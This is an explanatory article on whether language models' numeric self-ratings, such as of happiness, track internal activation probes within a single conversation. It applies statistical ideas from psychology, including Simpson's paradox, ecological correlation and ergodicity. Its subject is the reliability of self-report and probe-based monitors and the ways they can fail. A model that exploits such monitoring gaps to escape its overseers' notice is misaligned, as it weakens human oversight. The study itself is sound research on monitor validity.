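# When correlations between language models' self-reports and internal states fail within a single conversation

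## The question and the measurements behind it

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about themselves. If a user asks one to rate how happy it is from 0 to 9, it outputs a digit. Researchers with a copy of the model can also examine its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes text. Some patterns in the activations go along with cheerful or gloomy writing. The digit and these patterns are two measurements of what is nominally one state, and researchers correlate them over many conversations to find out whether the digit follows the activations. If the correlation is high, people might trust the digit in a single conversation or build an alarm on it. Whether the correlation justifies this is largely a statistical question, and psychologists have studied the same question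 in humans since at least the 1940s.

People want such a monitor for several reasons. *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026) starts from safety, where it matters whether a model's reports about its own processing are reliable. Another reason is model welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that count morally. People working on it have to judge how likely it is that a report of distress reflects anything inside the model. Self-reports are also easier to get than activations, because anyone can ask a model a question. Reading activations requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, and the owners of many commercial models keep those private.

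*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) calls a self-report introspective if it describes an internal state accurately and a causal process links that state to the report. In the paper's failing example, Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described a creative process that included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. That account most likely came from human writing about writing. The passing example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a low setting, Gemini inferred from its own recent replies that its temperature was "relatively low", though at a high setting it did not give an accurate answer. Anyone could have read those replies, so the definition does not require privileged access to an inner life. Because correlation alone cannot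 establish the causal link that the definition requires, Martorell also tests self-ratings by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether the rating changes.

### Probes

A layer's activations at one position in a text are a list of a thousand or more numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. A probe is a direction in this space. To find the direction for happy versus sad, Martorell has the model answer 20 neutral questions (one asks what photosynthesis is) twice each, once under an instruction that it is "really, profoundly happy" and once under a matching instruction that it is sad. The probe is the direction from the average of the activations over the sad answers to the average over the happy ones.

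The October 2026 revision of the study adds a correction, because in some models a single coordinate varies so much that it swamps the rest. With h⁺ and h⁻ for the two average points and Var⁺ and Var⁻ for the variances around them, the direction is

v ∝ (h⁺ − h⁻) / ½(Var⁺ + Var⁻),

where the division goes coordinate by coordinate and a final step scales v to length one.

The score of a new piece of text is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching entry of the direction. With two dimensions instead of thousands, a direction of (0.6, 0.8) gives the activations (2, 1) a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The activations (1, 1) score 1.4, so the first point counts as happier.

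The models in the study have between 16 and 62 layers, and Martorell measured each one at the layer that best separated 20 short happy texts from 20 short sad ones, none of which had been used to find the direction. At that layer, the two groups of texts were 3.1 to 6.3 standard deviations apart, depending on the model. For a probe of focus versus distraction, the gap was only 1.5 to 2.1. These figures somewhat overstate how well the probes would separate new texts, because Martorell used the same texts to choose the layer.

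A probe built this way picks up whatever differed between the two sets of answers. Because the instructions asked for the mood to show mostly in phrasing, a high score may mean little more than that the text is cheerful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives a similar warning about the company's own emotion probes. It reports evidence that the patterns influence behaviour, but cautions that they also respond to surface wording and context. The probe score is therefore imperfect too, and when it disagrees with the rating, the disagreement alone does not show which is inaccurate.

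Where in the text the score is taken also matters. The reading before the question, which Martorell calls Prior, averages over the model's latest reply, before any rating question has come up. The reading after the question, which Martorell calls Post, comes from the single position where the model begins its answer. By then the network has processed the question, including the word "happy".

### Numeric self-reports

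A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. To get a rating at a given turn, Martorell copies the conversation up to that point and adds a request to "rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9". The original conversation continues without the question, so one rating cannot influence the next.

A language model does not produce a digit directly. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and software then picks a token. Suppose the model gives probability 0.1 to the digit 4, 0.5 to 5 and 0.4 to 6. Software that always takes the likeliest token writes 5. The average digit is 4 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.4 = 5.3. If the probabilities at the next turn are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the written digit is still 5, but the average has dropped to 4.9. For all ten digits the rating is

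r = Σ i · p(i), with i running from 0 to 9,

where p(i) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that stand for the digit i, with or without a space in front, and rescales them so that the ten sum to one. The rescaling hardly changes anything: in Martorell's data the digits took 99.9% of the probability on average.

The averaging is useful because the written digits barely vary. Entropy, a measure of variety, would be 3.32 bits if all ten digits came up equally often and 1 bit if only two digits were used, equally often. In the October revision, the entropy of the most likely digit was between 0.53 and 1.06 bits across the four states (happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity). But the average requires the output probabilities, and someone who sees only the text of a chat has only the digit. The argument from closed models is therefore weaker for this kind of rating than for self-reports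 in general.

### Turns inside conversations

In the October revision, eight models each discussed 100 topics once, over ten turns per topic. This gives 800 conversations and 8,000 turns, but far fewer than 8,000 independent observations, because the turns of one conversation share a topic and each reply builds on all the text before it. Conversations on the same topic, such as "Another rejected application", also have something in common whichever model takes part, and all conversations of one model share its weights and probes. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, warn that treating such data as independent is widespread and often produces wrong results.

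The standard picture of data like these comes from the psychologist Raymond Cattell. In *P-Technique Demonstrated in Determining Psychophysiological Source Traits in a Normal Individual*, Cattell, Cattell and Rhymer (1947) distinguished correlating test variables across persons, called R-technique, from correlating them across occasions within a single person, called P-technique. By 1952 Cattell had developed this into a box whose three sides are persons, variables and occasions, as Hamaker (2024) describes in *Intra-individual versus inter-individual variation*. For language models, conversations take the place of persons, the probe score and the rating are the variables, and turns are the occasions. A slice at turn 3 contains one pair of probe score and rating from every conversation, while a slice at one conversation contains its ten pairs in order.

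(One could also put whole models in the place of persons. Conversations are the better choice here, because it is a conversation that someone would review or interrupt.)

Hamaker warns that "intra-individual" usually refers to one particular case, whereas "within-person" often refers to an average over the separate results of many cases. The same ambiguity could confuse readers here, so it helps to distinguish four associations.

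### Four associations in twelve turns

The numbers below are invented. Three conversations have four turns each, and higher values mean happier on both measures.

| Turn | A: probe | A: rating | B: probe | B: rating | C: probe | C: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 6 | 8.5 | 7 |

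- The pooled correlation treats all twelve rows as one list. It is 0.74.
- The between-conversation association uses only the bottom row: do conversations with higher average probe scores also have higher average ratings? They do, with a correlation of 0.94.
- The conversation-specific association uses the four turns of one conversation. It is −0.95 in A, −0.63 in B and −0.32 in C.
- The within-conversation association averages over those three, which gives −0.63.

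The pooled correlation is therefore strongly positive, even though within every conversation the rating tends to be lower when the probe score is higher. A correlation is a sum of products (each row's distance from the average probe score times its distance from the average rating) divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances. Over all twelve rows, that is 54 / √(87 × 62) = 0.74. Differences between the conversations' averages contribute +60 to the 54, and movement within the conversations contributes −6. The averages are so far apart that the +60 easily outweighs the −6.

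In *Types of variation*, Schuurman (2025) describes the pooled ("grand") correlation as a mixture of the between correlation and the average within correlation, weighted by how much each measure varies at each level. Here 83% of the variance in probe scores and 90% of the variance in ratings lies between conversations. Multiplying each correlation by the square root of the product of its two variance shares, then adding the results, gives 0.945 × √(0.83 × 0.90) − 0.632 × √(0.17 × 0.10), which is 0.74 again.

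The choice of topics therefore affects the pooled figure. To widen the range, Martorell wrote 40 of the 100 topics to bring out one end of one of the four states, such as boredom or impulsiveness. Each conversation keeps the same topic throughout, so these topics probably add mostly to the differences between conversations. The number of pairs also gives those differences more weight in the pooled figure. One model's 1,000 turns form 499,500 pairs, of which only 4,500 (under 1%) compare two turns of the same conversation.

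Reversals like the one in the table occur in people. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives the example that people who are faster at mental tasks are generally also more accurate, yet any one person who hurries makes more mistakes. Complete reversals may be uncommon. In a simulation by Pavlides and Perlman that Kievit and colleagues cite, they occurred in 1.67% of random tables of the simplest kind. But even without a reversal, a monitor is useless for following a conversation if the association within conversations is near zero.

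The correlation within people can also be much stronger than the correlation between their averages. Bakdash and Marusich constructed data for ten people, with five measurements each, in which the common within-person correlation is 0.96 and the correlation between the people's averages is 0.13. They also point out that a common within-person correlation near zero can occur either because the two measures are unrelated in everybody or because they are strongly related in opposite directions in different people. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at each person's correlation separately.

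### Three uses of a monitor

Suppose a company can use only its model's self-ratings to tell when the model is in a bad state. What the company needs from those ratings depends on what it does next.

It might rank conversations by average rating and have staff read the worst ones, which relies on the between-conversation association. In the table, A has both the lowest average rating and the lowest probe scores, so the reviewers open the right conversation. Anthropic does something similar with probes in place of ratings. It ran probes on every transcript during most of Mythos 5's post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes the assistant's behaviour), had a Claude-based system filter the top-scoring ones, and reviewed the most concerning by hand. The company has also correlated its emotion probes with the model's ratings of its own sentiment on a 7-point scale, and the strongest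 correlations were between 0.3 and 0.4 in size. That calculation pairs a probe reading with a rating from each interview, so it is relevant to ranking interviews but gives no information about change within an interview.

Following a conversation as it unfolds relies instead on the association specific to that conversation. Between turns 2 and 3 of conversation A, the rating rises from 1 to 3, which looks like a recovery, while the probe score falls from 4 to 1. Someone watching a new conversation will not know its association and has to use the average association across earlier ones. That average is a safe substitute if the process is ergodic, which Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity*, explain as having the same statistical properties whichever case one measures and whenever one measures it. Otherwise, its safety depends on how much conversations differ.

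An alarm has to be right about a single turn. One that goes off whenever the rating is 2 or lower, in any conversation, uses both the general level of the conversation and the movement inside it. In the table, it goes off at turns 1, 2 and 4 of conversation A but misses turn 3, which has the lowest of the twelve probe scores. An alarm that compares each rating with the conversation's own average depends only on the conversation-specific association, and it does worse here. When set to go off at one point below average, it picks turn 2 of A, where the probe score is highest. Even with a good conversation-specific association, an alarm would still make many errors, because a correlation summarises many turns. At a correlation of 0.8, the typical error in predicting the probe score from the rating is still 60% as large as the ordinary spread of probe scores in that conversation.

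## The mathematical argument: when a result across cases holds for one case

Anyone following a new conversation has to rely on what earlier conversations have shown. The mathematical argument for when this is justified is fairly short, and an early version of the problem arose with census tables.

### From census tables to ergodicity

In the first half of the twentieth century, sociologists often wanted to study individuals but had data only for areas. They would correlate, say, the percentage of immigrants in each state with the percentage of residents who could not read, and treat the result as if it described individuals. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson called this kind of figure an ecological correlation and compared it with the correlation across individuals, using 1930 US census data on everyone aged ten or over.

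| Correlation of illiteracy with | Persons | 48 states | 9 divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The correlation between illiteracy and race has the same sign in every column, but it is more than four times as strong for the nine large divisions as for individuals. The correlation between illiteracy and foreign birth changes sign. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the country, yet states with many immigrants had less illiteracy, presumably because immigrants tended to settle where more of the native-born could read.

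Robinson also printed the counts for four of the nine divisions, all in the North and West. Among the residents of each, the correlation between race and illiteracy is less than 0.04, whereas the correlation across the nine divisions is 0.946. If we treat conversations as the divisions and turns as the residents, the 0.946 corresponds to the between-conversation association.

The idea predates Robinson. Gelman (2011), in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, quotes Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer, who trace it to a 1939 article by Thorndike and say that Selvin named it the "ecological fallacy" in 1958.

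Daily measurements of one person and the turns of a conversation come in a set order, unlike the residents of a census division, and this adds a second way for the inference to fail. The psychologist Peter Molenaar addressed both problems in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), where "idiographic" means concerned with the individual case. He borrowed the idea of ergodicity from physics, and *When Average Isn't Good Enough* suggests he was the first to make this connection. The requirement that every case have the same statistics at all times is strict. In an example from *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity*, if smoking were ergodic and 20% of a population smoked, everyone would be a smoker for 20% of their life.

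Molenaar concluded that results about differences between people carry over to variation within one person "only under very strict conditions", which real psychological processes hardly ever meet. In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell (2009) wrote that analyses across people therefore rarely provide information about the individual, and that psychologists should analyse variation within individuals where the conditions fail.

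### The two conditions

Molenaar requires every case to follow the same dynamics (homogeneity) and the statistical properties of each case to stay constant over time (stationarity). Voelkle, Brose and colleagues (2014) explain in *Toward a unified framework for the study of between-person and within-person structures* that if both conditions hold for normally distributed measures, the averages and covariances across all persons at any one time equal those over time in any one person. Two small invented processes show why neither condition is enough alone.

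In one process, a coin toss sets the probe score at each turn to +1 or −1. The rating always equals the probe score in three quarters of the conversations and always has the opposite sign in the remaining quarter. These rules don't change over time, so each conversation is stationary. At any turn, the correlation across all conversations is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, but within each conversation it is +1 or −1. Someone who assumes from the positive average that the rating matches the probe score will be wrong at every turn in a quarter of the conversations.

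Such differences occur in people. In an example based on a 1993 study by Schmitz and Skinner, Hamaker and Schuurman describe some schoolchildren who try harder once they feel in control of their work and others who relax.

In the other process, every conversation follows the same rule for ten turns. The probe score at turn t is t plus random noise, and the rating is t plus independent random noise, each with a variance of 1. At any given turn, t is the same in every conversation, so only the noise varies and the correlation across conversations is zero. Within each conversation, t rises from 1 to 10. The variance of those ten numbers is 8.25, so the correlation between the two measures over the ten turns is about 8.25 / (8.25 + 1) = 0.89. A researcher who compared conversations at a single turn would find no relationship, although both measures rise together within each conversation.

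(The 0.89 would be of little use to someone watching for trouble, though. The rating follows the turn number. If the probe score suddenly dropped at turn 6, the rating would not reflect it.)

Homogeneity also requires cases to have the same averages. Hamaker and Schuurman describe a hypothetical diary study in which a drink lowers everyone's anxiety by the same amount, but on any given evening the people who have drunk more are more anxious. Differences in people's averages alone make the correlation across people positive, even though it is negative within each person.

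### What goes into a pooled correlation

A few lines of algebra show where the weights in the twelve-turn example came from. Write each probe score x as u + d, where u is the average of its conversation and d is the distance from that average at this turn. Write each rating y as v + e in the same way. Within a conversation u and v are constant, and the distances add up to zero, so over the whole data set the distances cannot covary with the averages. That leaves

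Cov(x, y) = Cov(u, v) + Cov(d, e),

and by the same reasoning Var(x) = Var(u) + Var(d).

Now let B_x be the share of the variance in x that lies between conversations, Var(u) / Var(x), and let B_y be the same share for y. The standard deviation of u is then √B_x times that of x, and the standard deviation of d is √(1 − B_x) times that of x. Since a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations,

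Cov(u, v) = r_between · √(B_x B_y) · SD(x) SD(y),

Cov(d, e) = r_within · √((1 − B_x)(1 − B_y)) · SD(x) SD(y).

Adding these two lines and dividing by SD(x) SD(y) gives the correlation over all turns:

r_total = √(B_x B_y) · r_between + √((1 − B_x)(1 − B_y)) · r_within.

Suppose that 70% of the variance in both measures lies between conversations, that the conversation averages correlate at 0.8, and that the correlation within conversations is −0.2. Then r_total = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.56 − 0.06 = 0.50. Many researchers would be pleased with a correlation of 0.50 between a self-report and an internal measurement. In this case it hides a rating that tends to move the wrong way, and quite different values would give the same total:

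| r_between | r_within | r_total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

So knowing the total correlation and both variance shares only narrows the within-conversation correlation to between −0.67 and 1. Narrowing it further requires data from within individual conversations.

Robinson's paper contains the same equation, solved for the correlation between averages:

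r_between = (r_total − √((1 − B_x)(1 − B_y)) · r_within) / √(B_x B_y).

With the numbers above, this is (0.50 + 0.06) / 0.7 = 0.80. Robinson used the equation to explain why correlations between areas tend to be high. If the correlation within areas is no stronger than the correlation over all persons, as Robinson thought was usual, the correlation between areas must be stronger than the correlation over all persons. Merging areas into bigger ones usually strengthens it further, as merging states into divisions did. Similarly, a developer who averages each conversation before correlating will usually get a stronger correlation than one who correlates single turns, even though the self-reports are no better.

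### Two oddities in the formula

Hamaker (2024), in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, derives this formula for many people measured at one time and points out two ways it can mislead.

In general, r_within is not the average of the correlations in the individual cases. Hamaker's *cross sectional correlation*, a page of worked examples for the paper, describes a population in which the covariance of the two measures is 1 for every person. For half of the people, both measures have a variance of 1.25, so their correlation is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. For the other half, both variances are 5, so the correlation is 1 / 5 = 0.2. The average person's correlation is 0.5. But r_within averages the covariances and the variances before dividing, which gives more weight to people whose scores vary a lot, and the result is 1 / 3.125 = 0.32.

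In the twelve-turn table of three invented conversations, both figures are −0.63 because each measure varies by the same amount in every conversation. Real conversations are unlikely to be so uniform. If a few of them account for most of the turn-to-turn variation, r_within mostly describes those few.

The pooled correlation can also mislead because its weights add up to 1 only if B_x equals B_y. In another of Hamaker's examples, 10% of the variance in one measure lies between people, against 90% in the other. Both weights are then √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. With a correlation of 0.5 between people and 0.32 within them, the total is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.246, which is weaker than either of the two. Similarly, if a model's self-rating stays almost constant throughout a conversation while the probe score varies widely, the pooled correlation can be low even though the correlations between and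 within conversations are both reasonably strong. A pooled correlation, whether low or high, therefore does not prove whether self-reports work.

The average of ten turns still contains some of the turn-to-turn movement, so an estimate of r_between from observed averages partly reflects the within-conversation correlation. *Observed Correlations between Person-means Depend on Within-person Correlations* (2024) is about this problem. In one of Hamaker's simulations, all 1,000 simulated people have the same true averages, so there are no true differences between them to correlate. The computed averages still correlate at 0.30, close to the within-person correlation of 0.32, even though each average covers 1,000 occasions.

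In the example with variance shares of 70%, the error is small. If the turns are independent, each ten-turn average retains a tenth of the within-conversation variance and covariance, so the observed correlation would be (0.56 − 0.006) / (0.70 + 0.03) = 0.76 instead of 0.80. The error grows when conversations differ little in their true averages or when neighbouring turns resemble each other.

### A snapshot is different from a pile of turns

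The formula holds for Hamaker's snapshot and for the pooled correlation, but the two need not have the same value. A snapshot at turn 3 measures how far each conversation is from the average of all conversations at that turn. The pooled correlation measures how far each turn is from a single average over all turns of all conversations, so it also picks up anything that rises or falls in all conversations together. (The correlation in one conversation starts from yet another baseline, the conversation's own average over time. *Intra-individual versus inter-individual correlation* traces the difference between the kinds of correlation to these different deviations.)

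The drifting process above is the extreme case. Every snapshot correlation is zero, and the pooled correlation of 0.89 comes entirely from the shared climb. Without drift, the snapshot and pooled correlations differ only by chance, though that difference can be considerable when there are few conversations. In the twelve-turn table, the snapshot correlations at turns 1 to 4 are 0.87, 0.50, 1.00 and 0.96, and the pooled correlation is 0.74. All of them are positive, even though the rating moves in the opposite direction to the probe score within each of the three conversations.

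A snapshot includes only one reading from each conversation, which avoids the error of treating 8,000 turns as 8,000 independent observations. But it isn't evidence about change within a conversation, because each score combines the conversation's general level with a momentary fluctuation, and one reading per conversation isn't enough to separate them.

### Is ergodicity really required?

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus found that ergodicity fails in several sets of repeated measurements on people, and in 2018 they wrote that group results carry over to individuals "only" if the process is ergodic. In a 2019 letter to the same journal, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried objected to the word "only". They see a continuum between ergodic and non-ergodic processes, and argue that a process on it can become ergodic once researchers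 account for the relevant differences between individuals and changes over time.

The diary study of drinking and anxiety shows that the objection is correct. People's averages differ, so the process is not ergodic. But if one subtracts each person's averages, the effect of a drink is the same in everyone, and an estimate from a hundred people holds for the next one. For conversations, the corresponding model would be

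rating = a_c + b · probe score + noise,

where a_c differs from conversation to conversation and b does not. The varying a_c breaks ergodicity. It does no harm to someone who wants to know whether a drop in the rating indicates a drop in the probe score, because that depends on b. (An alarm with one fixed threshold for all conversations would still suffer from the varying a_c.) The requirement for following a new conversation is therefore weaker than full ergodicity: the slope b has to be similar everywhere, and the noise has to be small enough for the slope to matter.

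Voelkle and colleagues, whose work Adolf and Fried build on, call this conditional equivalence. Their example is anxiety, measured by how nervous people say they are, how much they tremble and how much they sweat. Trembling does not indicate anxiety in a patient with Parkinson's disease, and neither does sweating on a hot day. Once researchers account for the disease, the heat and differences between men and women, the structure across people can match the structure within a person. Voelkle and colleagues therefore ask which factors make the two structures differ, and they examine four common ones: dependence of a series on its own past, subgroups, steady trends and cycles.

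Adolf and Fried add that researchers can also get there by design. If they assign people to a drug or a placebo at random, differences that nobody has measured balance out, and the effect is interpretable as a change within the average person, provided that things are stable over time. (The average person is still not any particular person. Half the patients might benefit and the other half get slightly worse.)

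Adolf and Fried say that Fisher and colleagues had briefly acknowledged this graded view in the original article, so the disagreement is smaller than the letter's title suggests. Molenaar and Campbell's statement that analyses across people provide no information about individuals goes too far if taken literally. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, a 2024 article, points out that scientists learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing people with each other. Comparisons across cases can support a theory of what happens within a case, even if the correlation does not transfer. But that requires a theory of the mechanism, and nobody yet has one for how a language model arrives at a rating of its own happiness.

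Conditional equivalence has a drawback too, because someone has to find out which factors matter. Adolf and Fried concede that the number of factors depends on the phenomenon, as does whether the conclusion remains meaningful after controlling for all of them. A rule that holds for healthy men on cool days is still useful, but with twenty more restrictions it would cover almost nobody.

*Measurement invariance within and between individuals* (Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues, 2014) shows that a limited form of equivalence, distinct from ergodicity, exists if a measure relates to the underlying state in the same way in all people and at all times. For a probe, a score of 2 would have to indicate the same amount of "happy" in every conversation. That is doubtful for probes that also respond to surface wording, because a model writing a children's story will use cheerful words for reasons other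 than a happy internal state.

### How often to expect it

No one can say what percentage of processes are ergodic, partly because the answer depends on how finely and for how long one measures. Hamaker and Schuurman note that many processes are roughly stationary over some stretch of time, even if none is stationary over a lifetime.

Hunter, Fisher and Geier (2024), in *What ergodicity means for you*, consider whether ergodicity could plausibly be the rule for social and behavioural processes. They use real data, simulations and analytic results to illustrate that within-person processes can be independent of differences between people. If the two are independent, a strong correlation across people does not make a strong one within a person more likely, and there is no reason to assume ergodicity by default. Voelkle and colleagues write that the requirements for full equivalence are "almost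 never met".

Current tests can identify violations of ergodicity but cannot confirm that it holds, according to *Beyond the cross‐section*, a 2025 article on why people fail to act on their intentions, which cites Hunter and colleagues. A test may find no violation because it had too little data. For this reason, some researchers now estimate how far a process departs from ergodicity. *Beyond Structure and Change*, an October 2026 study of children's intellectual development, assesses four separate kinds of correspondence between levels and reports a continuous estimate for each.

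### Conversations as cases

These works are all about people. Applying their conditions to conversations with a language model rests on reasoning, and measurements could show that parts of that reasoning are wrong.

Homogeneity looks unlikely when topics differ. A conversation about a rejected job application will probably have lower probe scores and lower ratings throughout than one about a birthday party. This difference alone affects only the averages, which a researcher can subtract. But the topic may also change the slope between probe scores and ratings. A model's self-ratings might stay modest when the user is grieving, regardless of its activations, but move freely in a light conversation.

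Stationarity is doubtful because a conversation changes as it goes on. It opens with greetings or a request, the replies adapt to the user, and the model has more text to process at each turn. Researchers have measured drift in models' states during conversations. As in the drifting process above, drift that affects both measures can produce a correlation even if the rating doesn't reflect any of the sudden changes.

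Ergodicity also concerns what happens when one case is observed for long enough, and a ten-turn conversation is too short to have a long-run average. A researcher can only average the turns that happened, and this average may be quite imprecise. Suppose each turn's probe score correlates at 0.8 with the score one turn earlier, at 0.64 with the score two turns earlier, and so on. The average of ten such turns is about as precise as the average of two independent ones. Correlations can be imprecise too. Even with independent turns and a true correlation of zero, one ten-turn conversation in twenty would show a correlation stronger than 0.63, positive or negative, by chance.

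Letting the conversation run for a thousand turns would give a more precise average, but of a different kind of conversation. The topic would change many times, and the model's behaviour in the first ten turns, where most users stop, would barely affect the average.

### One model, one set of weights

One objection is that Molenaar's homogeneity condition, which requires the same dynamics in every case, appears to hold for a language model by construction. People follow different dynamics because they have different genes and histories, but a single model with fixed weights produces all of its conversations.

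The premise is true, at least for one model at a time. Martorell's October data come from eight models, so the premise fails for a correlation pooled over all of them. But even within one model, a shared mechanism is a weaker condition than homogeneity. The weights determine what the model does with a given text, and conversations consist of different texts. Similarly, the same physical laws govern the body of the Parkinson's patient and the bodies of everyone else in the anxiety study, yet trembling means something different in the patient.

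It takes only a very simple fixed rule to produce unequal slopes. Suppose a model rates its happiness by

rating = 5 + k · (probe score − 5),

with k = 1 if the user has been chatting about personal matters and k = 0 if the user has asked for a businesslike tone. The weights are the same in both kinds of conversation. In the personal ones the rating equals the probe score, and in the businesslike ones it is stuck at 5 whatever happens inside. If half of the conversations are of each kind, the average slope is 0.5, which is right for none of them. Equal averages are no safer: even where k is 1 throughout, sad topics give lower ratings than happy ones.

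The process is still not ergodic if, as a defender might propose, the system's state includes the whole text so far. A single rule then governs all conversations and includes the rule for k. But in an ergodic process, every case would pass through the same states in the same proportions, given enough time. The text of a conversation only grows, so it never returns to an earlier state, and a conversation about a rejected application will not cover other topics, such as volcanoes, in the proportions found across all conversations.

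Different topics aren't necessary. In an example from probability theory, Pólya's urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. All urns begin alike and follow the same rule, and at every draw the chance of red across all urns is one half. But the chance within a particular urn depends on its earlier draws. If the first three are red, the urn contains four red balls and one blue, so the next draw has an 80% chance of being red. In the long run each urn settles on its own proportion of red, and every proportion between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The average across urns is therefore almost no help in predicting the proportion in any one urn.

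The Bactra Review's *Individual Strategy and Social Structure* describes the same thing in models of how social conventions arise: ergodicity disappears if the agents have unlimited memory of the past, because each population then locks into one convention for good. A language model is usually in this position over ten turns, since each reply is based on the entire conversation so far. A gloomy reply at turn 2, perhaps caused by an unlucky random choice of words, is still in the text at turn 9 and may make further gloomy replies more likely. Whether this effect is strong enough to matter in practice is an empirical question, and knowing that the weights are fixed does not settle it.

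The objection is right that conditional equivalence should be easier to reach for conversations than for people. Researchers can start the same model from the same opening a thousand times, with the same scripted user messages, and compare the results, which nobody can do with a person. These reruns are interchangeable before chance separates them, so they show how much the association varies when the starting point does not. Once the weights and settings are fixed, conversations can differ only through the text and the random choice of tokens, and the transcript records both. The reason two conversations have different slopes must therefore be somewhere in the transcripts, whereas a psychologist may never learn which childhood event made one patient different from another.

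It may still be hard to find, because a transcript contains thousands of words, any of which could affect the slope, and ten turns are few to estimate a slope from. All conversations share one set of weights, so it is worth checking whether their slopes are similar, but sharing weights is a poor reason to assume they are until someone has estimated how much the slopes differ.

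## Studies of people measured many times

Psychologists have estimated how much an association differs from person to person. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus did this in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (2018), using six existing data sets, each with dozens or hundreds of measurements per person.

### Six samples, analysed in two directions

- Sample 1: 78 people, of whom 43 had an anxiety disorder, depression or both and 35 were healthy. They rated their moods and behaviour on a slider from 0 to 100, four times a day for 30 days.
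- Sample 2: 69 people, most of them with post-traumatic stress disorder, panic disorder or both. Researchers recorded their heart rate and how much it varied with their breathing, about 925 times each.
- Sample 3: 83 people with personality disorders, who rated their positive and negative feelings once a day for 100 days.
- Sample 4: 63 people with depression, who rated their feelings ten times a day for six days before a drug trial.
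- Sample 5: 64 people who followed the same schedule before a course of mindfulness therapy.
- Sample 6: 535 members of the Dutch public, who filled in a diary three times a day for 30 days.

Each of these data sets can be laid out as a grid with a column for each person and a row for each occasion. Correlating two measures down a column gives one person's correlation over time, and correlating them along a row gives the correlation across people on one occasion. Fisher and colleagues calculated many correlations of each kind for nine pairs of measures. Both kinds use the same people and answers, apart from some trimming to make the grids roughly square.

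The table gives the average correlation in each direction, with the standard deviation of the correlations in brackets.

| Sample | Measures | Within persons | Snapshots across persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | depressed mood, loss of pleasure | 0.47 (0.23) | 0.75 (0.07) |
| 1 | depressed mood, worry | 0.40 (0.22) | 0.71 (0.08) |
| 1 | fear, avoidance | 0.23 (0.23) | 0.46 (0.11) |
| 2 | heart rate, its variation with breathing | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.39 (0.08) |
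| 3 | positive, negative feelings | 0.05 (0.23) | 0.01 (0.09) |
| 4 | positive, negative feelings | −0.33 (0.28) | −0.26 (0.07) |
| 5 | positive, negative feelings | −0.58 (0.21) | −0.50 (0.09) |
| 6 | calm positive, negative feelings | −0.46 (0.21) | −0.66 (0.07) |
| 6 | excited positive, negative feelings | −0.39 (0.22) | −0.43 (0.08) |

In sample 1, the snapshots make all three links look much stronger than they are in the average person, probably because the sample combines patients with healthy people. The patients are generally both more depressed and more worried, which raises the correlation on every occasion, whether or not a person worries more on their worse days. Sample 2 also combines patients with healthy people, but the groups did not differ in either heart measure, and its two averages are close. The topics that Martorell wrote to widen the range could have the same effect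 as the patients in sample 1.

The snapshots probably understate the contrast, because each one also includes momentary fluctuations. If half of the variance in fear and in avoidance lies between people, their true averages would have to correlate at about 0.69 to produce a snapshot correlation of 0.46. This follows from the formula for the total correlation: 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.23 = 0.46.

In samples 4 and 5, the link is slightly stronger within people than across them, so a comparison across people can also understate it.

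### How much individuals differ

Fisher and colleagues emphasize the spread of the correlations more than their averages. They summarize the variance as up to four times larger in individuals than in groups, but this figure comes from ratios of standard deviations, which range from 2.1 to 4, so the variances differ by a factor of about 4 to 16. They also calculate that, even where the averages agree, a range expected to cover 99.7% of correlations based on the group data would cover only 68% of individuals.

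These ratios are hard to interpret because they depend on how many people are in each snapshot. A correlation of 0.46 from 78 people has a sampling error of about 0.09, which could account for most of the 0.11 in the table. With 7,800 people, the sampling error would be a tenth as large and the ratio would probably be much higher, even though the individuals would be no more varied.

The spread of the within-person correlations is more useful on its own, and it is between 0.21 and 0.28 for all nine pairs. For depressed mood and worry, the individual correlations run from −0.11 to 0.89. The two are barely correlated in some of these participants, although some psychologists have argued from the strong link across people that depression and generalised anxiety belong in one class of disorders.

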